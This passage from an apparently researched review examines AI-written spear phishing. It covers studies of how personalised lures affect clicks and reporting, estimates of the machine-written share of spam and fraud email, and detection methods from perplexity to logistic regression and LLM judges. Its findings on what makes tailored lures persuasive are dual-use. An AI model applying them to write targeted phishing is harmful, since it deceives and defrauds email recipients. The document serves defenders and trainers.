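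All of the increase at the fourth level came from emails in which a named person mentioned the participant's coworker. GPT-4o wrote 300 of these, and participants would have clicked on 47% of them. The other 58 emails at that level came from a department or organisation, or from a person who didn't mention the coworker. The published figures imply that participants would have clicked on 12 of these (21%), a lower rate than at the first level. This may be because a coworker's name sounds natural in a message from another colleague but odd in one from a department. However, GPT-4o chose the senders, so the two sets of emails may have differed in other ways.

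Participants would also have reported fewer of the most detailed emails, with reports falling from about 25% of emails at the first level to 16% at the fourth. This is partly because more of them would have clicked. But even among those who would not have clicked, reports fell from 37% to 28% of responses, while deletions rose from 14% to 20%. Deleting a lure keeps the recipient safe, but the security team doesn't find out about it and can't warn anyone else.

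Participants knew that the emails were simulated, and the researchers did not measure clicks, so the 43% does not predict what would happen in a real inbox. The comparison between levels is more reliable, because every participant rated emails from all four levels. But it probably overstates how well personalisation works, because participants had supplied the facts themselves, whereas an attacker's profile may be wrong or describe someone else.

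### Why did people with long profiles click least?

At Braunschweig, more public information did not lead to more clicks. Czybik and colleagues divided the people they had found online into three groups of similar size, according to the length of their profiles. Some people in each group received a generic lure instead of a personalised one. Combining the hand-written and machine-written generic lures gives these click rates:

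| Profile length | Personalised, machine-written | Generic | Personalised ÷ generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| 477–656 tokens | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Over 656 tokens | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

For the people with the longest profiles, personalised lures did hardly any better than generic ones.

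The researchers attribute this result to the models writing vaguer emails when they had more information. To test this explanation, they measured how much of the wording remained after each stage.

They first compared each profile with the web text it was based on, using cosine similarity, which is 0 if two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. If a page about Ines mentioned ferns six times and the museum three times, a profile that mentioned ferns twice and the museum once would score 1 on those two words. Sixty per cent of short profiles scored at most 0.40, while the same share of medium profiles scored at most 0.28 and of long profiles at most 0.20, so the model reworded or dropped more of the text when it had more to summarise.

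The other two measures, which tracked how much of a profile reappeared in the email, hardly differed between short, medium and long profiles. The median share of reused tokens was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones. The profile and the email shared at most two of their most frequent words for 65% of short profiles, 62% of medium ones and 70% of long ones.

These differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to convincingly explain a halving of the click rate. Long profiles also contain more words. Seventeen per cent of 700 tokens is 119, while 18% of 400 is 72, so the emails to well-documented people may have contained more material from their profiles, although many of the shared tokens could be common words such as "the". The similarity between web text and profile fell sharply from short to medium profiles, yet clicks barely changed. Because the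 researchers collected clicks anonymously, they could not check whether the vaguest emails drew the fewest clicks.

Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are warier of email in general. If so, they should also have clicked less on generic lures, but their click rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.0% for the other two groups combined. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the groups that received generic lures were so small that the results are compatible with anything from a fall in clicks of more than half to a large rise. If long profiles reduced clicks equally for both kinds of lure, chance would produce a contrast like the one in the table about one time in seven.

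Wariness of unsolicited invitations in particular fits the figures better. Academics with a lot of public information probably receive many invitations to conferences and collaborations, which were the pretexts in many of the personalised lures. They may have learned to ignore such invitations without becoming more suspicious of a password reset. Long profiles can also contain more mistakes, such as facts about a namesake. The experiment did not test either explanation.

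A model that uses only one or two personal details in an email gains little from being given more. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports that the Instagram profiles in its test contained, on average, eight or nine names of people, places, organisations and the like, but only one or two details specific to the user reached each email. The emails contained 17 to 50 names of this kind, most of which the models had made up.

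### What recipients say

Francia and colleagues also asked participants what was convincing and what was unconvincing about the emails they had rated highest and lowest. They sorted 701 usable answers by the reasons people gave, and some answers contained several:

| Reason | Made the email convincing | Made it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit or favour | 72 | 23 |
| Fit with the person's work | 220 | 109 |
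| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| Tone and formatting | 152 | 174 |
| Sender | 61 | 84 |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 |
| Use of email for this purpose | 4 | 58 |

The survey asked everyone both what made a lure convincing and what gave it away, so the counts show what people notice when they look for these things, not how often each reason would decide whether someone clicks.

Participants trusted emails about things they did at work. One found a message about scheduling persuasive because scheduling was central to the job. But a third of the comments about how well the emails fit their recipients were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or too vague. One email told its recipient to bring lesson plans, and the recipient objected, "I don't do lesson plans". Another referred to an events team that did not exist. GPT-4o had correct facts about these people but still made such mistakes because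 it guessed the details of their jobs that it lacked.

Of the features participants mentioned, the channel most consistently made them suspicious rather than trusting. Some would have expected the request in Microsoft Teams, on an internal website or by phone. An attacker can learn from public posts that Ines is cataloguing ferns, but probably not that she and Tomas always share files through the museum's own system. Employees can therefore use their organisation's unwritten habits to help them spot a lure.

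Whether a tone is convincing also depends on the workplace. Someone in an informal office found a casual message normal, while others distrusted flattery, stock phrases or a greeting that nobody around them would use. Requests for passwords or account checks raised suspicion even when the email otherwise looked professional.

In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, volunteers explained their reactions to emails sent to their own inboxes. They most often gave the sender as a reason for suspicion, unsurprisingly, since the team had to use a made-up domain. The experts' invitation was not written for anyone in particular, yet about 20% of answers about it gave personalisation as a reason for trust, half the share for the machine-written emails. An offer that suits a whole group can evidently feel personal to its members.

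Personal details can also reassure people who cannot check them. Participants in the *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* user study rated 35 machine-written lures addressed to other people. Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten lures they found most suspicious, but in only two of the ten they found least suspicious. The real targets might have judged some of the details differently, because they would have known which were false.

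A lure can work without pressuring the recipient. In a survey at Braunschweig, people who had clicked on a personalised machine-written lure said they had felt little pressure and that the email had seemed personally relevant. But only 19 of the 498 people who clicked on any lure completed the survey, and it did not cover those who saw through the lures.

### Which features matter at work

In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) tested which email features change what people do, in an experiment on about 7,000 staff at a German university hospital. They wrote 12 emails that combined ten features in different ways, and sent each person one of them at random. Overall, 26% of staff typed something into a fake login page and submitted it, but the share ranged from 18% to 40% depending on the email.

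Greeting people by name raised the login rate by 2.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. This agrees with the meta-analysis that Hillman and colleagues cite. The exception was nursing and functional staff, whose rate rose by 6.2 points. An address that appeared to belong to the hospital made almost no difference overall.

The email's topic and how it framed the consequences had clearer effects. Emails about payroll did 5.5 points better than emails about an email account. Emails that warned of losing access did 6.7 points better than those that offered an improved system. Alarming words such as "caution" had no clear effect, perhaps because staff already associate them with phishing.

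These estimates depend on just 12 emails and ten features, so the researchers could hardly tell the effect of one feature from chance differences in wording or from the combined effect of two features. The finding that including a name had no clear benefit is more credible than any single figure because other studies found the same.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a weak link between personalisation and unsafe behaviour in a year of tests at 20 companies with the same owner. About 1,300 employees received more than 13,000 emails, and 5.1% of the emails led to a click, a download or another unsafe action. The correlation between personalisation and unsafe behaviour was 0.046, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

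A correlation this small can still reflect a meaningful difference, because correlations stay low when the outcome is rare. The results for the individual emails imply success rates of about 6% for personalised emails and 4% for the rest, a difference that would matter to a large company. Success rates also varied widely among the personalised emails. A notice that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in a project-tracking tool succeeded 36% of the time, although it went to only two of the 30 groups of staff. A vague request for help, which didn't resemble a specific event in an ordinary working day as the notice did, succeeded 0.8% of the time.

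A pretext can fit the target's routine without any personal research, as the parking email at the bank did. Hydari and colleagues cite an experiment with 7,225 undergraduates in which an email threatening their course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions of the email.

### Help for recipients and trainers

Francia and colleagues recommend teaching staff that personal details do not prove an email is genuine. Ines can check the message about the ferns by opening the museum's shared files herself, or by calling Tomas on a number she already has. Both checks work even if every fact in the email is correct, because she doesn't have to judge the text.

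They also suggest training examples that match people's jobs, though they did not test this. The hospital's results support the idea. A payroll email raised the login rate by 9.8 points among medical staff but by only 2.3 points among administrative and IT staff, for whom there was no clear effect. A single set of examples could leave some departments unprepared for the lures most likely to work on them. Trainers should also have staff practise reporting phishing emails, including those that staff recognise and would otherwise delete.

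Warnings inside the email can greatly reduce the number of people who fall for a lure. Tolsdorf and colleagues sent hospital staff a second lure, a cafeteria voucher, with various warnings. Without a warning, 16.5% tried to log in. Banners that identified the email as likely phishing reduced this by 80–94%, and the most effective version also replaced the sender's name with a notice that the address was untrustworthy. A subject-line tag that only marked the email as external had no clear effect. Many genuine emails are external too, so such a tag does little to help Ines spot a lure.

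However, the hospital knew which emails to flag, while a real filter must first recognise the lure. The researchers also did not measure how staff would respond after seeing banners mistakenly placed on harmless emails. These false alarms could teach staff to ignore the warnings.

Realistic tests can upset people. Of 530 hospital staff who had tried to log in and then answered a survey, 60% said they were at least moderately scared, and about 40% said they were at least moderately ashamed. A trainer who wants staff to report mistakes quickly has good reason to explain the exercise straight away and not to punish anyone who falls for it.

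## How much phishing in circulation is machine-written?

By April 2025, language models were writing about half of the bulk spam and about one in seven business email frauds in a large collection of malicious email. Neither category is quite the same as phishing, and the estimate is now 20 months old. Higher figures, such as the claim that 82.6% of phishing emails use AI, seem to be based on much more than the text of the lure.

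*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the email security company Barracuda, estimates that 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) messages were machine-written in April 2025. Spam is unsolicited bulk email, and much of it is advertising. In a BEC attack, the fraudster typically asks a senior person, such as a finance director, to transfer money. The estimates come from a study by Wei Hao and colleagues for the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda on hundreds of thousands of emails that the company had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

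### Using old email to calibrate a detector

An email carries no record of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, says in Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers* that the team could see an attack but not how the attacker had produced it.

The team got around this by using emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People had almost certainly written nearly all of these, so the team could count any that an authorship detector flagged as false alarms. The team also had language models write emails to see how many the detectors would catch.

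These two error rates make it possible to estimate the machine-written share of a large collection, even if the detector is often wrong about individual emails:

machine-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 2% of the old emails and catches 80% of emails known to be machine-written. If it flags 40% of this month's spam, the machine-written share is (0.40 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 49%. In every hundred emails, the detector catches about 39 of the 49 that are machine-written and wrongly flags about one of the other 51, for a total of 40.

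Hao's team ran three detectors, and all three showed a steady rise in machine-written messages after ChatGPT's release. The 51% and 14% figures come from the detector with the fewest false alarms, and the team describes them as minimums.

### Which way do the errors push?

Missed emails make the estimate too low and false alarms make it too high, but they don't affect the two figures equally. The table shows what the true shares would be if a detector had flagged 51% of spam and 14% of BEC emails. The error rates are invented:

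| Detector's errors | Spam | BEC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 14% |
| Misses 20% of machine text, wrongly flags 2% of human text | 63% | 15% |
| Misses 20% of machine text, wrongly flags 8% of human text | 60% | 8% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 8% hardly changes the spam figure but nearly halves the BEC figure. When most emails are human-written, false alarms make up many of the flags even if the false-alarm rate is low.

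The false-alarm rate could have risen undetected after 2022, because the team could measure it only on emails from that year. Fraudsters may since have changed their templates or started to write more like the chatbots they read. Using three detectors only partly guards against this, since all three might mistake the same tidy, formal prose for a machine's. However, a general change in how people write English would probably have affected both spam and BEC, and the machine-written share rose much faster for spam.

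Cidon told Channel Insider that people still wrote the vast majority of BEC emails, which need more careful tuning to the victim's situation. That need for tuning may well explain the lower figure. But many BEC emails are also only a line or two long, which gives an authorship detector little text to analyse, so it may have missed more of the machine-written ones.

The dataset contains only emails that Barracuda caught. If machine-written emails get past filters more often, their share of what people read will be higher than the study's estimate. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the shares could be quite different elsewhere.

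The models available in December 2026 are also better and cheaper than those of early 2025, and many more people use them. The machine-written share was still rising when the data ended, and it is probably higher now.

### What were the spammers using it for?

Attackers seem to use AI mostly to polish their emails. Barracuda reports that the machine-written emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than the human-written ones, but conveyed about as much urgency. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports Hao's conclusion that attackers were improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies.

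The finding about formality is a little circular. If a detector tends to flag formal, error-free prose, the emails it flags will be formal and error-free whoever wrote them. The finding about urgency is more informative, because there is less reason to think urgency influenced which emails the detectors flagged.

The team also found groups of emails that were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send several versions of a message to see which works best. But the emails alone don't establish why the wording varied, and spammers might simply have been trying to evade filters, which easily recognise identical messages.

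If a fraudster drafts a message to Ines, the botanist, in poor English and asks a chatbot to correct it, a detector would probably call the result machine-written because the model supplied the wording, even though the fraudster chose the pretext. The 51% must include many emails of this kind, so it is a poor measure of how often a model did the whole job.

Secondhand accounts have made the result sound broader than it was. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the study's 51% of spam as over half of "all spam and malicious emails" in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The combined share may be close to half, since spam vastly outnumbers BEC. But a reader would still conclude that AI writes most malicious email, when the study's figure for BEC, its most targeted category, was 14%.

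### What counts as a sign of AI?

The 82.6% figure comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training and email protection. It is the share of phishing emails KnowBe4 analysed between September 2024 and February 2025 that "exhibited some use of AI", according to Security Magazine's *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI*. Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025) reports that the data came from KnowBe4's own email security product.

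A year later the figure was slightly higher, but the unit had changed from emails to campaigns:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | April 2025 | Spam with machine-written text | 51% |
| Barracuda | April 2025 | BEC emails with machine-written text | 14% |
| KnowBe4 | September 2024 to February 2025 | Phishing emails with some use of AI | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4 | Six months before April 2026 | Phishing campaigns with some use of AI | Nearly 86% |

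The last row is from The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026). A campaign can include one email or a million, so the two KnowBe4 figures don't show a trend.

*What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (Jalal, Ravichandhiran and Dalela, 2026) describes the traces that KnowBe4's analysts look for. In one extortion email, the attacker had left in the chatbot's sentence introducing its answer, which is about as good as evidence of machine authorship gets. But other traces were in text that the recipient never saw, or in the code of fake sign-in pages, which contained long explanatory comments and large numbers of emojis.

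If "some use of AI" covers all of this, an attack on Ines would count even if a person wrote every word of the lure, as long as a model built the page behind the link. That would explain much of why KnowBe4's figure is so much higher than Barracuda's for roughly the same months.

Jalal and colleagues don't say how many traces an attack must show before it counts towards the 86%, or how often the method is wrong. Good examples show that AI-assisted phishing exists, but not how common it is. KnowBe4 could follow Hao's team and run its own test on phishing from before ChatGPT. If the test found AI in 40% of emails from 2021, the 86% figure would be unreliable.

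According to MediaPost's *Phishing For AI*, KnowBe4 found AI in 92% of "polymorphic" attacks, which consist of emails that are identical except for small details. A program with a list of synonyms can produce such variations without a language model, and the email grammar that Baki and colleagues built in 2017 could do considerably more. If KnowBe4 treats variation itself as a sign of AI, the 92% is partly true by definition.

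Darktrace, another security company, offers even weaker evidence of AI use. Its *How AI is changing the phishing landscape* says that signs of AI use increased over a year, citing a rise in novel social engineering techniques from 32% to 38% and in long messages from 27% to 33%. We would expect both changes if more attackers were using language models, but people can also write long emails and think of new tricks themselves.

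The claim behind the 82.6% figure has also grown stronger as publications have repeated it. The survey by Chen and colleagues states that 82% of phishing emails "incorporate LLMs" (large language models), which is a narrower and stronger claim than "some use of AI". Its appearance in an academic paper makes it seem better supported than it is.

### Where do 54% and 12% come from?

Security companies also often repeat the claim that 54% of people click on AI-written phishing, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Microsoft gave these figures in a summary of its *Digital Defense Report 2025* as the rates for "AI-automated phishing emails" and "standard attempts". Microsoft's later *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) presents them as click rates that "we are seeing" when attackers build AI into their phishing operations.

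The trial with 101 volunteers produced the same two figures, which Heiding and colleagues released in December 2024, ten months before Microsoft (2025) published its full report. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* also reports Microsoft's finding that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, the same figure that Heiding and colleagues got from their economic model.

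Microsoft was almost certainly restating the results of a small university trial. It sees an enormous amount of real phishing and could in principle have measured click rates itself, but it would have needed to know which emails a machine had written, which Hao's team had to estimate indirectly. It is also hard to believe that such a measurement would have matched the trial on both click rates and profitability.

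If so, "we are seeing" is badly misleading, because the 54% comes from 26 volunteers who had signed up to receive tailored emails, with no criminals involved.

Jalal and colleagues cite these figures as "industry data" that supports what KnowBe4's analysts see in real attacks. Particle.news' *AI Now Drives 86% of Phishing, KnowBe4 Says* credits Microsoft with finding that AI lures are 4.5 times as effective as human-written ones. The trial did not find this, because the human experts' email did just as well and the 12% was for toned-down spam. A reader of all these pages could easily think that several organisations had found the same thing independently, but the number probably goes back to one trial.

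### How much of it is personalised?

Within a few short paragraphs, Jalal and colleagues move from the 86% figure to describing today's phishing as "highly personalized", and then to the 54% click rate. They are claiming that AI helped to produce the emails, that the emails are tailored to their recipients, and that they work better. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a model could reword the same supermarket voucher email ten thousand times without personalising any of the versions.

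The limited field data on personalisation suggests that it is uncommon. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used language models to classify 6,000 emails that people had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition. The models classed 3,937 (65.6%) as spear phishing, and two human reviewers agreed with 99% of a sample of these classifications. Only 8.6% of the spear-phishing emails were rated as personalised, so the definition of spear phishing must have been loose. Of the emails that the researchers generated themselves, 75–92% were rated as personalised.

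The researchers acknowledge that attackers may have used AI for some of the emails from 2023 onwards, and some of the 8.6% may be among them. But emails that are both machine-written and personalised can't make up more than 8.6% of the spear phishing in that sample.

A much larger and newer collection also looks like mass mail. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that the APWG collected between June 2025 and June 2026. Five themes made up 72% of them: promotions, invoices, account problems, romance and rewards. Only 6,499 emails, or 0.2%, posed as internal business email, the category closest to a message from Tomas about the fern catalogue.

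An email's theme is only a rough guide to whether it was tailored, because an invoice email can mention something the recipient really bought. Mass themes dominate the collection even though Park and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which makes each mass mailing count for less than its true volume. But if a model rewrote one message many times, the versions would all stay in the collection as separate emails despite their common origin.

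Both collections depend on someone noticing and reporting the email, which probably makes personalised phishing look rarer than it is. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants would have reported 25% of the least detailed lures but only 16% of the most detailed. If real recipients behave the same way, correcting for this difference would raise the 8.6% to about 13%, still a small minority. The correction can't account for lures that nobody recognised, which could be the most carefully tailored ones.

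### Is it more successful in practice?

The evidence that personalised machine-written lures work better comes from experiments such as those by Czybik and colleagues and Heiding and colleagues. Field data on success is mostly loss figures, which don't separate machine-written emails from the rest.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, more than for any other type of crime. Reported losses were over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. The total omits losses by victims who never complained, and the FBI counts business email compromise (BEC), where a single payment can be very large, as a separate crime.

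APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) records an 88% rise in BEC attacks that asked for a wire transfer, and a 45% rise in the average amount requested, to $61,732. AI may have contributed by making the emails easier to write, but attackers can ask for more money without a language model. The average also covers only what attackers requested, which may be very different from what they received.

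Park and colleagues' collection included 10,352 emails that asked only for a cryptocurrency payment. These emails contained 2,539 different wallet addresses. Public records showed that 215 of the wallets (8.5%) had received at least one payment, for a total of $414,979. The true sum could be higher, because payments in Monero, one of the currencies, can't be seen. This is unusually direct evidence that phishing makes money, but it doesn't show whether the machine-written emails earned more than the others.

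Running a calibrated detector on the emails that led to losses, which banks, insurers and police forces often have, would help show whether machine-written emails succeed more often than others. This would be better than comparing losses before and after ChatGPT, because too much else has changed since 2022. Suppose language models wrote 14% of all BEC emails but 30% of those that resulted in a payment. The machine-written emails would then be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest. If the share were 14% in both groups, machine authorship would have made no difference to the success rate, although it could still have let attackers send more emails.

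## How do detectors recognise a machine-written phishing message?

A detector can measure how predictable a message's words are, compare the message with labelled examples, or have a language model judge what the sender wants. Predictable wording suggests that a machine wrote the message but doesn't reveal the sender's intent. A program trained on labelled examples can recognise either authorship or intent, depending on the labels. Using a language model to judge intent directly is the most useful method now that many honest people also draft their email with AI.

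### Measuring how predictable the words are

In likelihood testing, a language model scores a text instead of writing one. For each word, the detector records the probability that the model gave it after all the earlier words. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but the product shrinks with every word, so all long texts look improbable. Perplexity corrects for length:

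perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of words, and p1 to pN are their probabilities. If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing each word from ten equally likely ones.

Suppose a large language model scores three texts of four words each (all the probabilities are invented):

| Writer | Probabilities of the four words | Product | Perplexity |
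|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.06 | 2 |
| A person | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.005 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| A Markov chain | 0.5, 0.1, 0.02, 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | 100 |

The human text has higher perplexity than the language model's text and lower perplexity than the Markov chain's. A detector that flagged only low perplexity would therefore classify the Markov chain's text as human.

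A language model's text looks too predictable because the generator mostly picks words it rates as likely, and the scoring model, trained on similar text, gives much the same words high ratings. People often choose words that no model would rank near the top. Ines, the botanist, might write that one of her ferns is sulking. *GLTR* (2019), which presents a tool that highlights words by how expected they were, reports that human-written text draws on a wider range of a model's possible words. The difference is most noticeable where the model puts nearly all the probability on a few words. After "I look forward to hearing from", for example, a generator will almost always write "you", while a person will occasionally write something else.

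A Markov chain's text looks too surprising because each word depends only on the few words before it. The chain built from the runner's posts could write that the club starts at noon because "club" was no longer among those few words when it reached "at". A scoring model that uses more of the preceding text still includes "club", so it gives "noon" a low probability.

### Relative entropy

This test works only if the scoring model uses more preceding words than the generator does. If both use the previous two words, the scoring model will not flag the output, because every three-word sequence in it also occurs in real text. This was a practical problem in the 2000s, when spammers filled emails and blog comments with random text and detectors also used models that relied on only a few preceding words. *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring* (Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon, 2008) notes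 that simple statistics such as sentence length easily expose lists of keywords, and that checks for near-duplicates catch text copied from other websites, but detecting the output of better generators required a different test.

Their solution relies on relative entropy, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it can measure how much an extra word of context changes the prediction of the next word:

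relative entropy = sum over all next words of P(word | long context) × log2[P(word | long context) ÷ P(word | short context)]

In the runner's posts, "noon" and "dawn" each have probability 1/2 after "starts at", but "dawn" has probability 1 after "club starts at". The relative entropy is 1 × log2(1 ÷ 1/2), or 1 bit, so the word "club" strongly affects which word comes next. The detector penalises a text that continues "club starts at" with "noon", because "noon" never follows that phrase in the posts. If the extra word of context doesn't change the probabilities, the relative entropy is zero and there is no penalty.

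Perplexity can't make this distinction. A rare word such as "frond" raises the perplexity of a good sentence about ferns, even though the word fits those around it. In a later account of the work, Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2011) report that ordinary language models detected most generated texts but missed those from Markov chains with long contexts. The relative entropy method detected these too, especially after training on a large collection of text, presumably because a small collection contains too few long word sequences to show which words are strongly linked.

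Today's language models use so much context that perplexity alone should expose most Markov text. Attackers have little reason to use Markov chains any more, so modern likelihood tests are mainly used to find text that is too predictable.

Such a test is unreliable on short messages. If the last word of the language model's text in the table were an unusual surname with a probability of 0.0001, the text's perplexity would rise from 2 to 17, higher than that of the person's text. In a text of 100 words, the same surname would raise it only from 2 to about 2.2. A human-written notice about parking permits could also easily score as machine-written, because it may use the same predictable phrases as thousands of other notices.

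### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised classification starts with a collection of labelled emails. A program turns each email into a list of numbers, called features, and learns which numbers tend to go with which label. The features can include how often each word occurs, the number of commas, exclamation marks or spelling mistakes, the proportions of nouns, verbs and pronouns, and the average sentence length. Spelling mistakes used to be a useful sign of phishing, but language models make very few.

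Simple word counts give too much importance to words that occur everywhere. A common correction is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

TF-IDF = (times the word occurs in the email ÷ words in the email) × log10(emails in the collection ÷ emails containing the word)

Suppose the collection has 1,000 emails. "The" occurs in all of them, so its logarithm is log10(1,000/1,000) = 0, and its value is also 0. "Fern" occurs in only ten, so its logarithm is log10(1,000/10) = 2. In a 100-word email that contains "fern" three times, the word's value is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06.

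One of the simplest classifiers to use these values is logistic regression. It multiplies each value by a coefficient, adds the results to a starting number, and converts the total into a probability:

score = starting number + coefficient 1 × value 1 + coefficient 2 × value 2 + …

P(phishing) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the starting number is −1, "account" has a coefficient of 40 and a value of 0.05, and "fern" has a coefficient of −10 and a value of 0.06. The score is −1 + 2 − 0.6, or 0.4, which gives a probability of 60%. During training, the program adjusts the coefficients until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Afterwards, anyone can read the coefficients and see which words made an email look suspicious.

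The same method can learn to classify emails by intent or by authorship, depending on whether the training emails are labelled "phishing" and "harmless" or "machine" and "person".

### How well do the classifiers score?

In *Machine Learning and Watermarking for Accurate Detection of AI-Generated Phishing Emails*, Brissett and Wall (2025) used TF-IDF and logistic regression to classify 2,000 emails. Half were phishing emails from the Nazario collection, a long-standing public archive, and half came from WormGPT, a language model built for malicious use. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the emails and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every email was tested once. The classifier labelled 1,993 emails (99.65%) correctly.

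This score is hard to interpret because the paper describes the human-written emails as phishing in one place and as legitimate in another. If they are phishing, as the archive's name suggests, the classifier learned to tell whether a person or a machine wrote an email, and the score doesn't show whether it can separate phishing from harmless mail. In a passage about watermarks (hidden marks in generated text), the paper also reports an accuracy of 83.62% for logistic regression alone, but doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

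Another experiment by Brissett and Wall suggests that the test was easy. They had a program sort the emails into two groups by vocabulary, without any labels. One group contained only machine-written emails, and the other contained all the human-written emails plus 35.5% of the machine-written ones. If a program can separate most of the emails without labels, the human-written and machine-written emails must differ in obvious ways. Those differences may come from authorship, but they may also come from the emails' age and subjects.

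The study from Teesside University used 60 features of style instead of a list of words. Its best classifier, XGBoost, was right 96% of the time. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Three of the most useful features were the number of imperative verbs, the density of clauses and the use of first-person pronouns. Imperative verbs may partly reveal intent, since a lure has to tell the reader to do something, but much ordinary office email does that too.

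A more elaborate classifier reads the words in order. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, built one small enough to run inside an email program. They trained it by distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one. The larger network, MobileBERT, had 25.3 million parameters. The small one, an LSTM that reads in both directions, had 4.5 million.

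The researchers first trained MobileBERT to recognise phishing. They then trained the small network on both the correct labels and MobileBERT's probabilities, weighted equally. The probabilities show how clear each case is, which a label of "phishing" or "harmless" does not. An email that MobileBERT rates at 60%, for example, must resemble both kinds. The researchers also softened the probabilities, so that 98% became about 88%, because the small network can learn little from near-certain answers.

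They tested the network on a mixture of 27,384 emails, which included both human-written and machine-written phishing. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 | Time to classify the test emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 4.5 million | 96.67% | 6 seconds |
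| MobileBERT | 25.3 million | 98.56% | 42 seconds |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 98.98% | 37 seconds |

The small network scored about two percentage points lower but ran much faster, which could be a worthwhile trade-off for a company that filters millions of emails. It also keeps the emails on the user's own device.

The network's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of harmless emails. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that phishing makes up roughly 1% of email. If 100 of 10,000 emails were phishing, the network would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 160 harmless emails, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

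The emails that Eskandarian and colleagues used may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. About 98% of the harmless emails in their real-world pool came from the Enron archive, while the largest set of phishing emails dated from 2024, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising office email from 20 years earlier. The network's accuracy fell to about 90% when humans wrote the phishing emails in one of the training and test sets and machines wrote those in the other.

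In a comparison of vocabularies, machine-written phishing shared more words with harmless email than older phishing did. Classifiers that depend on a few telltale words will therefore probably become less useful as more attackers use language models.

### Asking a language model about intent

A language model can judge an email without special training. Heiding and colleagues gave two models the sender's address, subject line and text of each email in their test, and asked how likely the email was to be suspicious, from 0 to 100. They gave the models no examples or list of warning signs, and counted a score of 50 or more as a detection.

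Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed only ten of the 363 phishing emails, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did far worse:

| Kind of email | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| Machine-written lures for real people | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Machine-written lures for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Conventional phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Lures by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

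A different cut-off would not have improved GPT-4o's detection much, because the model gave harmless emails an average score of 22 and the lures Claude wrote for invented people an average of 24. Claude's averages were 15 for harmless emails and between 76 and 84 for the various kinds of phishing, so the choice of model can evidently matter more than the method.

All ten of Claude's misses were conventional phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest to detect. This is possibly because some of these emails came from a 2007 collection that contains spam as well as phishing. A low score for an old advertisement may be reasonable.

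Claude detected all 301 machine-written lures, but the same tool wrote them all from the same template of instructions, so the result may not apply to lures written in other ways. When the researchers asked Claude to explain its suspicions, it often mentioned the sender's address and other details about the sender. It may therefore have recognised implausible senders rather than the wording, and it might do worse on a lure from a colleague's hijacked account.

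### What zero false alarms in 18 emails can show

Claude's perfect result on the harmless emails is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 15%, as a short calculation shows. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless emails, the chance that it gets 18 right in a row is (1 − f)^18. The limit is the f that would produce a perfect result only 5% of the time:

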